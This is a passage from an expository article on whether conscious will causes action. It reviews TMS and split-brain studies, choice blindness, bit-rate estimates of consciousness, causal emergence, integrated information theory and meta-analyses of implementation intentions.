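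Sohn, Kaelin-Lang and Hallett (2003), in *The effect of transcranial magnetic stimulation on movement selection*, tried to repeat the result of the original experiment, which Hallett had worked on. They pointed out that the original participants could tell which side the coil was on before they chose. Responses under 200 milliseconds were also rare, making up 7% of the trials with motor stimulation and under 2% of the others. In the new experiment, six people had a coil on each side of the head, and the pulses came from either coil at random.

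| | Pulse to the motor cortex | Pulse into the air |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the hand opposite the pulse, all responses | 210 of 470 (45%) | 217 of 464 (47%) |
| Chose the hand opposite the pulse, responses within 200 ms | 53 of 119 (45%) | 62 of 137 (45%) |

The pulses made no difference. Stronger pulses and a larger coil over the top of the head didn't produce a bias either. Sohn and colleagues tested only 11 people in all, so they could have missed a small effect, but Wegner's argument depends on an effect that researchers can reproduce.

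Stimulation of the parietal cortex has also given mixed results. *Hand choice is unaffected by high frequency continuous theta burst* (Fitzpatrick, Dundon and Valyear, 2022) describes an earlier study by Oliveira and colleagues, in which single pulses to the left side made people more likely to reach for a target with the left hand. Pulses to the right side did not reliably change their choices. Fitzpatrick and colleagues used a 40-second burst of pulses beforehand, which should make the area less active for a while. In 20 people, stimulating either side had no effect on hand choice. They had published their predictions before collecting data. The method may explain the difference, since Oliveira's pulses arrived while people were preparing to reach.

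Lawson, Spivak and colleagues (2023), in *Alterations in Brain Activity Induced by Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, gave seventeen people five minutes of pulses meant to dampen the motor cortex on one side. The participants then chose between pairs of nearly identical pictures of things like paper clips, pressing a key with the left hand for the left picture or the right hand for the right one, and explained their choices. After stimulation of the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, they chose the left picture 356 times and the right picture 239 times. Stimulation of the other side had the opposite effect. In both cases they cited colour, size or shape as readily as they did after a sham treatment, and said "not sure" no more often.

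Each picture was paired with one hand, so the pulses may have made people favour a hand without affecting which picture they liked. Lawson and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the sound of the coil, which came from one side, had influenced the choices. Even if the effect is real, the participants pressed the key they meant to press, and a hidden influence on a decision doesn't stop the decision from causing the movement. The participants seem to have been wrong only about why they made their choices.

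### The split brain and its interpreter

The most famous invented explanation comes from a teenager known as P.S., whose surgeons had cut his corpus callosum to control his epilepsy. In experiments published in 1978, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed him two pictures at once while he looked at the middle of a screen. The picture on the right, a chicken claw, reached only the left half of his brain, and the picture on the left, a snowy scene, reached only the right half. Asked to point to related pictures in front of him, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a snow shovel with his left.

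When someone asked him why, he answered at once that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had no information about the snow. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes up a coherent story about whatever the person does. Patients also invented reasons for following instructions. When the word "walk" reached only the right hemisphere, one patient got up and, when asked why, said he was going to get a Coke.

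Wegner thought that such patients invent intentions to satisfy the general assumption that they consciously will their actions. The shovel story shows how easily a person can confabulate without knowing it. But P.S. did have a sensible reason for choosing the shovel, which was the snow, and his mistake was about what that reason was. He was right that he had chosen the shovel, and he may have meant to.

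Few people have had this operation, and they usually have a long history of severe epilepsy. P.S. was also unusual because his right hemisphere understood a good deal of language. Researchers disagree about how far the operation divides a person's awareness. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients and found that they could report the presence and place of an object on either side, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. However, they couldn't compare objects on opposite sides. Pinto's group concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious agent.

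Gazzaniga and Lukas Volz replied that the patients might be using other routes. Each half of the brain has some control over the arm on its own side, connections deeper in the brain remain, and one hemisphere can pick up clues from what the other makes the body do, as when a patient pressed a pencil into his palm. If awareness is divided, P.S.'s left hemisphere was explaining a choice the right had made. If it isn't, he was one person who had lost track of why he acted, which is closer to an ordinary mistake.

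### Reasons people give without knowing them

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of the mistakes people ordinarily make when explaining their own behavior. In one study, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but the share of shoppers who chose each one rose from left to right: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied its influence when it was suggested to them.

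In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then named a brand of detergent. Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide. Students usually remembered the words but explained their answers by saying, for example, that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes that lead to their judgments. When asked why they did something, people apply a theory about plausible causes. If so, outsiders should give the same explanations, and often they did. Students who read versions of a passage from Updike's *Rabbit, Run* with different parts removed were poor judges of which parts had affected them. Their answers resembled the guesses of people who had only heard about the experiment.

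Wegner and Wheatley extended the idea to the will, suggesting that the feeling of willing also comes from a theory that explains the regular relationship between thought and action. The philosopher Peter Carruthers makes a similar claim as part of a general argument about self-knowledge.

The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the participants could not have known what the experimenters knew. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position by comparing many shoppers. To detect it in herself, a shopper would have to know which stockings she would have chosen from a different arrangement. Not knowing this doesn't show that she was unaware of what went on in her mind as she chose.

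Ben Newell and David Shanks added in 2014 that position may not have been the immediate cause of the choice. Shoppers who went from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it was worse than the one before would tend to end up with the pair on the right. A shopper who denied choosing by position would then have been correct. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thinking more accurately when they say what is on their minds during a task than when someone asks them to explain it afterwards.

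These objections weaken the broad conclusion that people can't observe their own thinking, but not the narrower finding that people readily give causes they haven't observed and don't notice that they are guessing.

That finding concerns why people act. When the coffee drinker says she wanted coffee because she was tired, she may be wrong, and perhaps it was the smell. But her mistake about where the desire came from gives no reason to doubt that her decision to have coffee made her reach for the cup. Similarly, a shopper who is wrong about why she preferred the fourth pair can still have picked it up because she had decided on it.

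The mistakes would support something like the inefficacy claim only if they showed that people's conscious reasoning did not contribute to the decision. Nisbett and Wilson's results don't distinguish any shoppers who chose the last pair because they thought it felt softer from any who thought of the softness only when someone asked.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues used a card trick to test whether people would explain choices they had not made. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter put both photographs face down, slid one across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a second card hidden behind the first to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

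The 120 participants noticed the swap at once on 13% of those trials. Including cases in which people said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%. They noticed more often when they had unlimited time to look at the faces, but not when the two women looked less alike. Many gave reasons that applied only to the wrong face. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none. The reasons for swapped faces were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those for the others. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% thought they would notice such a swap.

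The researchers called this choice blindness and have found it with more serious topics. In 2012 they used a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers to moral questions. When participants read their answers aloud and discussed them, 69% accepted at least one of two reversed statements.

Shimojo (2014), in *Postdiction*, suggests that reconstruction after the fact may be a general principle of the brain, operating over milliseconds to months, though he says the mechanisms may differ. Someone who defends the wrong photograph probably draws on memory and a wish to make sense, which may have little in common with seeing a coloured spot move.

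Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) suspected that people could describe their choices better with help. They repeated the card trick, but for some choices a trained interviewer first helped the participant recall the moment of choosing step by step, without asking for the reasons behind the choice. After these interviews, participants detected the swap 80% of the time. Petitmengin's group agreed with Nisbett and Wilson that we are usually unaware of how we decide, but concluded that we can become aware of it with the right kind of attention.

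The interviews also gave people more time to think about the face they had chosen, and this alone might help them notice when they got a different one. A person can remember that she chose the woman with short hair without knowing what made her choose. So the high rate of detection is good evidence that choice blindness depends on attention, and weaker evidence that people can observe their own reasons.

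In the card trick, participants decided on a face and pointed to it before the experimenter interfered. They were then wrong about which face they had chosen, and so about why, but their intention had already caused them to point.

People who accepted a swapped photograph were later more likely to choose the face they had first rejected when they saw the same pair again. In a 2018 study, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues reversed people's answers to political questions and found that their attitudes shifted towards the false answers, sometimes for as long as a week. The shift was larger in people who had also explained the false answer.

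## Arguments from information theory

People who explain their choices wrongly are usually guessing about brain events they could not observe. Some writers have used information theory, the mathematics of messages that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, to argue that almost everything the brain does is hidden in this way. They estimate that the senses deliver millions of bits per second, of which a person is conscious of a few dozen at most, and conclude that consciousness can hardly control what we do. Other theorists have since used the same mathematics to argue that conscious decisions do cause our actions.

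### Counting bits in behaviour

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such questions can pick out one thing from 2²⁰, or about a million. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses the game Twenty Questions for a first estimate of the speed of thought. If the guesser usually wins, the other player must have chosen from about a million things in the few seconds she took to think of one. That is 20 bits in a few seconds, or at most about 10 bits per second.

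An outcome that everybody expects carries less information than a surprising one. Shannon's formula for the average information, or entropy, of a set of possible outcomes is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each outcome and Σ means adding up over all of them. A fair coin gives 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives 0.47.

Before researchers can apply the formula to a person, they have to decide which of her actions count as different. When she scratches her toe, her finger moves a slightly different distance each time, so the more finely they measure it, the more bits she seems to produce. Zheng and Meister solve this by giving her a task. If she is typing a copy of a manuscript, hitting another key counts as a different action, but taking 92 milliseconds over a keystroke instead of 91 does not. They subtract any variation unrelated to the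 task, including mistakes, and divide what remains by the time she took.

In 1952 the psychologist William Hick had people press the key that matched whichever of two to ten lamps had lit up. Their reaction times rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Ray Hyman found the following year that each extra bit of information added the same amount of time to people's reactions. The rate was about 5 bits per second, so doubling the number of lamps, which adds one bit, adds about a fifth of a second.

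### Eleven million bits in, sixteen noticed

In *The User Illusion*, Nørretranders compared estimates of how much information the senses take in with studies, some from the 1950s, of how many distinctions people can consciously make. In *Tor Nørretranders on the User Illusion of Consciousness*, an interview on The Jim Rutt Show podcast, he put the figures at about 11 million bits per second entering the brain and about 16 reaching awareness. He recalled critics accusing him of not taking the depths of the mind seriously, and replied that anyone interested in the design of a table still needs to know its size and weight.

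His figures came from several researchers, most of them German. *16 bits per sec* (2007), a blog post, reproduces two diagrams from the book. In the first, by the engineer Karl Küpfmüller, a thick line represents the millions of bits that go from the senses to the brain. About as many go from the brain to the body. A thin line represents the tiny share that passes through consciousness. The second, by a group known as the Erlangen School, shows the same contrast.

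Nørretranders also popularised a table by the physiologist Manfred Zimmermann. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives its figures as 10 million bits per second for vision, 1 million for touch, 100,000 each for hearing and smell, and 1,000 for taste. These add up to 11.2 million, presumably the source of the famous figure of 11 million. Zimmermann put conscious processing at no more than about 40 bits per second.

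All of these numbers are rough. In the 1950s Homer Jacobson estimated that the ear takes in about 8,000 bits per second, less than a tenth of Zimmermann's figure. Xie and Alanwar say that nobody has produced a modern total for touch. The estimate for vision is better supported, since researchers who recorded from the guinea pig's retina and scaled the result up to the human eye also arrived at roughly 10 million bits per second.

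The numbers have also changed as people repeated them. *Searching for the Majority*, a paper on voluntary control, gives 11 million bits entering and 50 reaching consciousness, and cites the Encyclopaedia Britannica's website. An older physiology paper, *Information-Theoretical Aspects And Information Processing*, gives a billion bits entering and 100 selected for conscious perception. In all of these sources, though, at least a hundred thousand times more information enters than people can report.

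Nørretranders concluded that consciousness mainly discards information. The result is a simplified picture, which he, like Dennett, compared to a computer desktop. For Nørretranders, the picture covers the outside world as well as the self. He thought that evolution had shaped it to help an animal survive, and that it need not resemble what it represents. He also thought that because the brain takes time to produce the picture, a person learns what she is doing after she has begun to do it.

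### What a question mark can carry

Nørretranders became interested in discarded information through the work of the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued that moving information does not have to dissipate energy but erasing it always does. Nørretranders later coined "exformation" for information that a message depends on but that its sender deliberately leaves out.

His favourite example is an anecdote about Victor Hugo, who went on holiday after finishing *Les Misérables* and wanted to know how it was selling. He sent his publisher a letter containing only a question mark, and the publisher replied with an exclamation mark. Each letter carried a few bits at most. But Hugo had condensed all his worries about the book into the question mark, and the publisher had looked at the sales and reviews before condensing them into the exclamation mark. Each man could infer what the other had left out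 because both knew about the book.

The story is awkward for Nørretranders's larger argument. If one punctuation mark can stand for everything Hugo wanted to know, a message with few bits can still be important, and the same should be true of the 16 bits of consciousness.

### The "I" and the "Me"

Nørretranders called the conscious part of a person the "I" and the whole person the "Me". He remembered playing in goal as a boy and finding himself in mid-air, stopping a ball, before he realised that anyone had kicked it. He later showed the Danish footballer Michael Laudrup a video of a match and asked whether he had been aware of what he was doing. Laudrup said it just happened. Nørretranders also noticed that he danced well until he began to wonder how he looked; in his terms, only the "Me" can dance gracefully.

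He used this distinction to interpret Libet's finding that the brain starts preparing a movement before the person reports wanting to make it. He argued that the "I" doesn't start the movement but the "Me" does, so the "Me" has free will. He compared the "I" to the head of a company who is the only person in the building who doesn't know that the staff run everything. He also said in the interview that the conscious decision comes half a second before the movement, but Libet's own figure was about a fifth of a second.

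This is close to the position of Velmans and Dennett, who also counted unconscious processes as part of the person, so it does not support the no-responsibility claim. It sounds more like the inefficacy claim, but the examples are too narrow to establish that claim. A goalkeeper has no time to deliberate over a shot, but he had time to decide to play in goal and to practise, and neither of these "just happened" as the save did.

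### A typist's ten bits

Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at Caltech, and his graduate student Jieyu Zheng measured what people do instead of what they are aware of. Their main example is an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute. At five letters to a word, she makes 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit, so her rate is about 10 bits per second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 4.7 bits, and her rate would be 47 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, which shows that they rely on the predictability of English.

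Other tasks gave results of the same order:

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising a string of 1s and 0s (world record) | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
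| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

Solving a Rubik's Cube blindfolded is a good test of whether slow fingers limit the rate of information processing, because the solver studies the cube before moving it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In 2023 the American speedcuber Tommy Cherry inspected a cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold, a rate of about 11.8 bits per second. He took only slightly longer to solve the cube than to study it, so perception seems to run at about the same speed as movement.

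Zheng and Meister think the figure for speech is too high because it still includes some of the redundancy of language. Even so, their "10 bits per second" stands for a range from about 5 to about 40.

Zheng and Meister compare this with the roughly one billion bits per second that arrive from the senses. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and an eye has about 6 million cones, for a total of about 1.6 billion bits per second. The optic nerve carries at most 100 million, because the retina has already compressed the picture, so the size of the gap depends on where one measures. Nørretranders had found a ratio of nearly a million to one, while Zheng and Meister's is a hundred million to one.

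Zheng and Meister call the ratio perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science. Poor components can't explain the slowness, since a single nerve cell in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person does. They suggest that the brain evolved to steer an animal that could only be in one place and take one path at a time, and that human thinking still follows a single path as a result.

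### Balance, posture and the view from the window

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that this calculation leaves out most of what the nervous system does. People rely on a constant flow of unnoticed signals to stand, walk and recover from a stumble. He told The New York Times (2024) that counting these signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate". In a published comment, Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argued that the unconscious control of movement occupies most of the nerve cells in the central nervous system.

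Zheng and Meister considered whether people take in a great deal of information unconsciously, but mainly in the context of learning. They discuss kittens raised in surroundings painted with vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees, compared with 180 for a normal kitten, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself. Even if their brains learned the new range perfectly, they acquired only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, of information. This is a good argument that slow changes to the brain need little information, but it doesn't establish how much information a person uses each second to stay upright.

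Sauerbrei still thought the estimate "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. His objection limits the 10-bit figure to deliberate choices, and this helps Nørretranders, who wanted to show how much the "Me" does without the "I".

The rate may not measure consciousness. The calculation counts the typist's correct keystrokes without measuring what she is aware of, so it gives 10 bits per second whether she attends to each letter or thinks about dinner while her fingers work. Much of her typing may therefore belong to the "Me".

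The rate also does not measure how much she experiences. When the coffee drinker looks at her desk, she seems to see the colour of the cup, the steam, and the papers around it, but she only picks up the cup. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) estimates the information in the experience itself. It assumes 200,000 bits for each distinguishable moment and 15 such moments per second, which gives 3 million bits per second, nearly 200,000 times Nørretranders's figure.

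Zheng and Meister would call much of this detail an illusion, known as subjective inflation. People see little detail or colour a few degrees from the centre of their gaze, but they feel that the whole scene is sharp because they find it sharp wherever they look. Dinner guests who close their eyes can say surprisingly little about the room. These are good reasons to doubt the 3 million bits. But a guest who can't describe the curtains may never have experienced them, or may have experienced them and forgotten, and Dennett and Kinsbourne thought nobody could settle this kind of question. So researchers have measured how much people can choose and report, but they still have to assume how much people experience.

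### Steering through a narrow channel

Even if conscious thought does run at 10 bits per second, it could still control what a person does. Ten bits are enough to pick one of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, prepared routines every second. A railway signaller who sets the points to the left or the right supplies a single bit, and that bit determines where a train of several hundred tonnes will go, although the engine moves the train and the rails guide it.

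Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, uses this idea to explain why people's measured rates are so low. A skilled Rubik's cube solver makes only a few high-level choices per second, such as which face to turn next. Each turn requires the solver to grip the cube, coordinate many muscles, and correct the movement by touch and sight. Practised motor programs, the spinal cord, and the mechanics of the cube handle all this, and none of it counts towards the 10 bits. Jiang was writing about brain implants and left open whether conscious will is an illusion.

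Similarly, the coffee drinker who chooses between coffee, tea and nothing supplies less than 2 bits of information. If that choice starts her arm moving, it controls the reach, even though she couldn't say which muscles she used.

The process that chooses may have an even lower capacity. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain their stimuli were and how long people saw them, then estimated capacity from how accurately people responded. Their estimate was 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control, the set of processes that select what the mind works on next. These processes have the lowest rate yet direct the others, so a low rate does not show that a process lacks influence.

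The fact that a slow channel could be in control doesn't show that consciousness is. The head of a company can close a factory even if she reads only one page a month. To find out whether she runs the company, one would have to check whether factories close when she orders it, not how much she reads. Nørretranders's claim that consciousness arrives too late likewise depends on Libet's evidence about timing, which has the weaknesses already described, and the information rates add no further support.

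A channel of 10 or even 40 bits per second can't carry the detailed commands that keep a person upright or move her fingers, so people don't consciously direct each muscle. The low rates also support the inference claim, because a person who can report so little of what happens in her brain has no complete record of why she moved and has to work it out from the information she has.

### When the larger scale carries more information

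Nørretranders answered people who say that physics leaves no room for free will by citing the physicist Philip Anderson. Everything political is ultimately made of atoms, but nobody could work out from the atoms how a neighbour will vote. This is a point about what people can calculate, so someone could accept it and still insist that the atoms do all the causing. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has made the stronger claim that a description in terms of larger units can capture causes better than one in terms of their parts.

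In 2013 Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed to measure this with effective information, a quantity that Tononi and Olaf Sporns had introduced ten years earlier. An experimenter puts a system into each of its possible states equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information is the average amount she can learn about the next state from knowing which state she set. It equals the entropy of all the results together minus the average uncertainty that remains once she knows the starting state.

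For example, a system might have four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves to one of those three, each with a probability of one third. If it is in D, it stays there.

- If the experimenter sets each state equally often, each of the four also turns up a quarter of the time as a result. The entropy of the results is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.
- When she sets A, B or C, she remains uncertain between three results, which is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. When she sets D, she is certain. The average is (3 × 1.585 + 0) / 4, or 1.19 bits.
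- The effective information is therefore 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

Now suppose that she treats A, B and C as one state, "moving", and D as another, "still". Moving always leads to moving, and still to still. If she sets each of the two equally often, the results have an entropy of 1 bit and she is never uncertain about the result of a setting, so the effective information is 1 bit. The less detailed description gives more information about which state leads to which, and Hoel and his colleagues call this causal emergence.

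Grouping helped here because it removed randomness. It can also help when several states lead to the same state. If A, B and C all led to A, and D led to D, nothing would be random, but an experimenter who saw A could not tell which of the three states she had set. The effective information would again be 0.81 bits, and grouping A, B and C would again raise it to 1 bit.

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, compares causal emergence to the physics of heat. The molecules of a gas collide in ways physicists can describe only with probabilities, while the laws of temperature and pressure are dependable. Similarly, many different patterns of firing in the coffee drinker's nerve cells could amount to the same decision to have coffee and lead to the same reach. In that case, the decision would give us more information about the reach than any one pattern does.

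If correct, the argument from effective information would answer the general argument for epiphenomenalism, which holds that physical events in the brain are enough to cause behavior and so mental events cause nothing. If a decision is a state of the brain described on a larger scale, it is not a separate cause from the activity of the nerve cells, and it may be the better candidate for the cause. But an unconscious decision could also be such a state. Effective information does not measure awareness, so it can't show that conscious decisions in particular cause movements.

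### Disputes about effective information

The gain in the four-state example comes from how often the experimenter sets D, which is a quarter of the time before the grouping and half of the time afterwards. If she keeps to the original proportions, the grouped system also has 0.81 bits. If she sets D half of the time in the ungrouped system, that system also has 1 bit. So the larger scale doesn't contain any information that the smaller one lacked, and a critic can say that grouping merely changed the experiment.

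Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, builds a defence on this fact. Shannon defined the capacity of a channel as the most information it can carry when the sender uses its signals in the best proportions. Hoel treats a system's causal structure as a channel and argues that, for some systems, only a description on the larger scale uses the channel's full capacity. This makes the result less mysterious, but whether it also makes the larger scale a stronger cause depends on whether a fair test has to treat every state in a description equally. Someone who thinks the experimenter may choose any proportions has no reason to prefer the larger scale.

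Other objections concern the choice of measure and grouping. *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) acknowledges that effective information is only one way of measuring causation. *Emergence* (2025), a review, points out that researchers have to choose a grouping beforehand or search for the one with the highest effective information. The second method is guaranteed to find the grouping that most favours the theory.

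*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes later work that also requires the large-scale states to predict the small-scale ones to a set accuracy. The four-state system would do badly on this test, because knowing that it is "moving" leaves 1.585 bits of uncertainty about whether it is in A, B or C. That might not matter for the coffee drinker, since explaining why she picked up the cup doesn't require knowing which nerve cells fired.

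Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepts that the original theory was incomplete, partly because it relied on effective information. Hoel argues that this measure finds too little emergence, while most critics feared it found too much. The revised theory starts from more basic ideas about causation and divides a system's causal contributions among its scales, whereas the first version picked a single best scale. This suits everyday explanation, in which the decision, the nerve cells and the muscles can each contribute to a reaching movement. Finding a causal contribution at the scale of decisions would therefore not show that the other scales contribute nothing.

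Causal emergence is still a long way from being applied to free will. Researchers have looked for it in brain scans, but they cannot put a living person's brain into each of its possible states, so they have to estimate the effects from the activity they record. They would then still have to show which large-scale states were conscious decisions.

### Integrated information and free will

Tononi's integrated information theory is meant to identify which states are conscious. Its supporters start from features they think every experience has, such as being a single whole, and ask what a physical system would need to have them. According to *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023), the main requirement is that the system have causal power over itself that cannot be reduced to the powers of its parts. Researchers can test for this by setting the states of some parts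 and observing the others while holding everything outside the system fixed.

Two switches can illustrate a simplified version of the calculation. Suppose each switch always copies the position that the other was in a moment ago. Someone who sets both can predict the next position of both, which is 2 bits. Someone who looks at only one switch, while the other moves at random, can predict nothing about the next position of the switch they are looking at. Cutting the connection therefore destroys all 2 bits, which are the integrated information. If each switch instead copied its own last position, cutting them apart would destroy nothing, and the theory would count them as two separate things.

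In a larger system, integrated information, written Φ, is the information destroyed by the cut that does the least damage. According to the theory, the group of parts with the highest Φ among all overlapping groups is conscious. That group may be made of large units because, as *Emergence as the conversion of information* notes, Φ can rise at larger scales for the same reasons that effective information does.

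*Only what exists can cause* (2022), by Tononi and colleagues, applies integrated information theory to free will. Roughly, they argue that something exists in its own right only if it has causal power over itself, as a whole. The conscious part of a brain is such a whole. Its individual nerve cells and atoms are not, because they exist only as parts of it or from an outsider's point of view. Since only what exists in its own right can cause anything, they conclude that the conscious person causes her willed actions and her nerve cells do not. They add that she has real alternatives, acts for reasons, and bears responsibility for what she does.

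This reverses the general argument for epiphenomenalism. Tononi and colleagues hold that the conscious whole is a cause, which leaves the nerve cells with no causal role. Most people who reject epiphenomenalism wouldn't go so far, since they can say that the coffee drinker's decision moved her arm through her nerve cells.

The argument depends on accepting both the theory of consciousness and its unusual view of what exists. A neurologist who stimulates a few cells in the motor cortex and sees a thumb twitch has good reason to think that those cells caused the twitch. Telling her that the cells don't exist in the required sense changes what "cause" means, and no experiment on movement could show that she should accept the change.

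Tononi's theory of consciousness is also in dispute. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that a large, simple grid of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain, although it does nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted this and held that such a grid would be conscious, which most critics count against the theory. Researchers also can't calculate Φ for a brain, so they have to rely on indirect predictions. A group of just 100 nerve cells can be divided in two in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways, and the theory requires a search through every overlapping group as well.

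But if the theory is right, whether consciousness causes a movement depends on where in the brain the movement begins. If the activity that sets off the coffee drinker's reach belongs to the group with the highest Φ, her consciousness caused it. If the activity builds up elsewhere and only later affects that group, something other than her consciousness started the reach, and the inefficacy claim could be true of it. The theory doesn't guarantee that every action that feels willed begins in that group, and she couldn't tell from the feeling whether hers did.

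## Evidence that conscious plans change behaviour

If conscious plans affect behaviour, people who make a plan should act differently from people who don't. Psychologists have tested this by asking some people, chosen at random, to make a plan and then counting how many act on it. Wegner instead collected cases in which people feel they willed an action they didn't perform, or act without feeling that they willed it, and drew conclusions from them about action in general.

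### From some actions to all of them

Nahmias (2002), in *When consciousness matters*, objected that Wegner's cases are exceptions. Two equal lines can look unequal, but that doesn't make sight useless for finding the door. Likewise, people at a séance may push a table without consciously intending to, but someone's conscious intention to pick up her coffee still moves her arm. Conscious intentions can cause some actions even if similar actions sometimes happen without them. Mele has similarly argued that evidence about automatisms can't show that conscious intentions play no part in any of our actions.

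The inefficacy claim therefore needs the further premise that the brain produces all voluntary actions the way it produces the exceptional ones, without help from conscious intentions. Wegner suggested something like this when he wrote that automatism may be the rule, and that the mind adds the feeling of will to some actions. But Nahmias points out that another explanation fits the séance equally well. Perhaps the sitters' movements differ from ordinary actions because conscious intention plays no part in producing them. Brain recordings comparing the two kinds of movement might decide between these explanations, but Wegner didn't offer any.

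Sharlow adds in *Yes, We Have Conscious Will* that Wegner made the generalisation look easier by counting automatisms as actions. If an electrical current made an anaesthetised man's arm reach for a glass of water, most people would say that the arm had moved, not that he had reached for the glass. This shows that an action takes more than the right movements. It doesn't settle whether table-turning is an action, since Wegner and Wheatley called it voluntary because instructions and rewards can start or stop it.

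Wegner's side could try to supply the missing premise in several ways. Wegner argued that having one system produce actions and another estimate who produced them is simpler than a mixture, but this concerns the feeling of will and leaves open what intentions do. Timing experiments don't supply the premise either, because they don't show that conscious intentions always come too late. A more promising approach is to show that people can pursue goals without consciousness. Custers and Aarts (2010), in *The Unconscious Will*, argue that they can, although we usually think that pursuing a goal starts with a conscious decision.

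Much of the evidence for unconscious goals comes from priming experiments, and psychologists have argued fiercely about whether subtle cues affect behaviour. Even if they do, this would show only that a person can pursue a goal without consciously choosing it, not that conscious choices have no effect when people make them. The psychologist John Bargh estimated that our moment-to-moment reactions are "99.44% automatic". If he was right, consciousness would matter less than most people think, but the inefficacy claim would still be false of the remaining reactions.

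Wegner's examples also mostly concern thoughts that come just before an action. But people decide to drive home, water the plants or propose marriage before they settle the details. A typist decides what to write without willing each keystroke. Before any of the readiness potentials appeared, Libet's students had agreed to bend their wrists at some point. Nahmias thinks that much of conscious will's influence on behaviour comes at this earlier stage, and that people feel most responsible for the plans and policies they make then.

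Wegner wrote little about planning. He granted that knowing what one will do and being able to tell others is useful, but he insisted that feeling in control of a planned action is not a direct sign that one's thoughts controlled it. This is again his claim that the feeling of control is an inference, which is compatible with plans having a large effect.

### "If X happens, I will do Y"

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes goal intentions from implementation intentions. After the trouble over her colleague's cup, the coffee drinker might form the goal intention to stop taking other people's coffee. An implementation intention specifies what she will do and when: "If I see a full cup on the counter, I will ask whose it is."

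The Behavioral Scientist's online guide *Implementation Intentions* describes a typical experiment, published by Paschal Sheeran and Sheina Orbell in 2000. They sent questionnaires about cervical screening to women at a medical practice in rural England, and 114 replied. One group also had to specify when, where and how they would make an appointment. According to medical records, 92% of this group went for screening within three months, compared with 69% of the others. Both groups were already keen to go, so the result may not apply to reluctant women.

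When researchers decide at random who makes a plan, a participant's existing inclinations can't explain why she was in the planning group. This largely rules out a hidden cause of both the plan and the action, in the way that a change in the atmosphere causes both a falling barometer and a storm.

Researchers usually report the size of the effect as *d*, the difference between the average scores of the planners and the comparison group, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average planner does better than about 74% of the comparison group when *d* is 0.65, and about 61% when *d* is 0.27.

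*Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found an average effect on goal achievement of *d* = 0.65. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) pooled 642 tests and found smaller effects. Plans worked better when they had an if-then form, when people rehearsed them and when people cared about the goal.

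Two other recent analyses cover narrower topics. Crawshaw, Squires and colleagues, in *Action and Coping Planning for Health Behaviour Change*, reviewed 266 randomised trials with 369,930 participants, most of them on behaviours such as exercise, diet, alcohol use, smoking and taking medicine. Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, combined 42 studies of children whose average age was about ten and a half.

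| Analysis | What it covers | Average effect (*d* or a close equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| Gollwitzer and Sheeran | 94 tests of reaching a goal | 0.65 |
| Sheeran and colleagues | 642 tests, all outcomes | 0.36 |
| The same | Behaviour only | 0.27 |
| The same | All outcomes, with the strictest correction for publication bias | 0.15 |
| Crawshaw and colleagues | Health behaviour, as participants reported it | 0.19 to 0.37 |
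| Breitwieser and Reinelt | Children | 0.31 |

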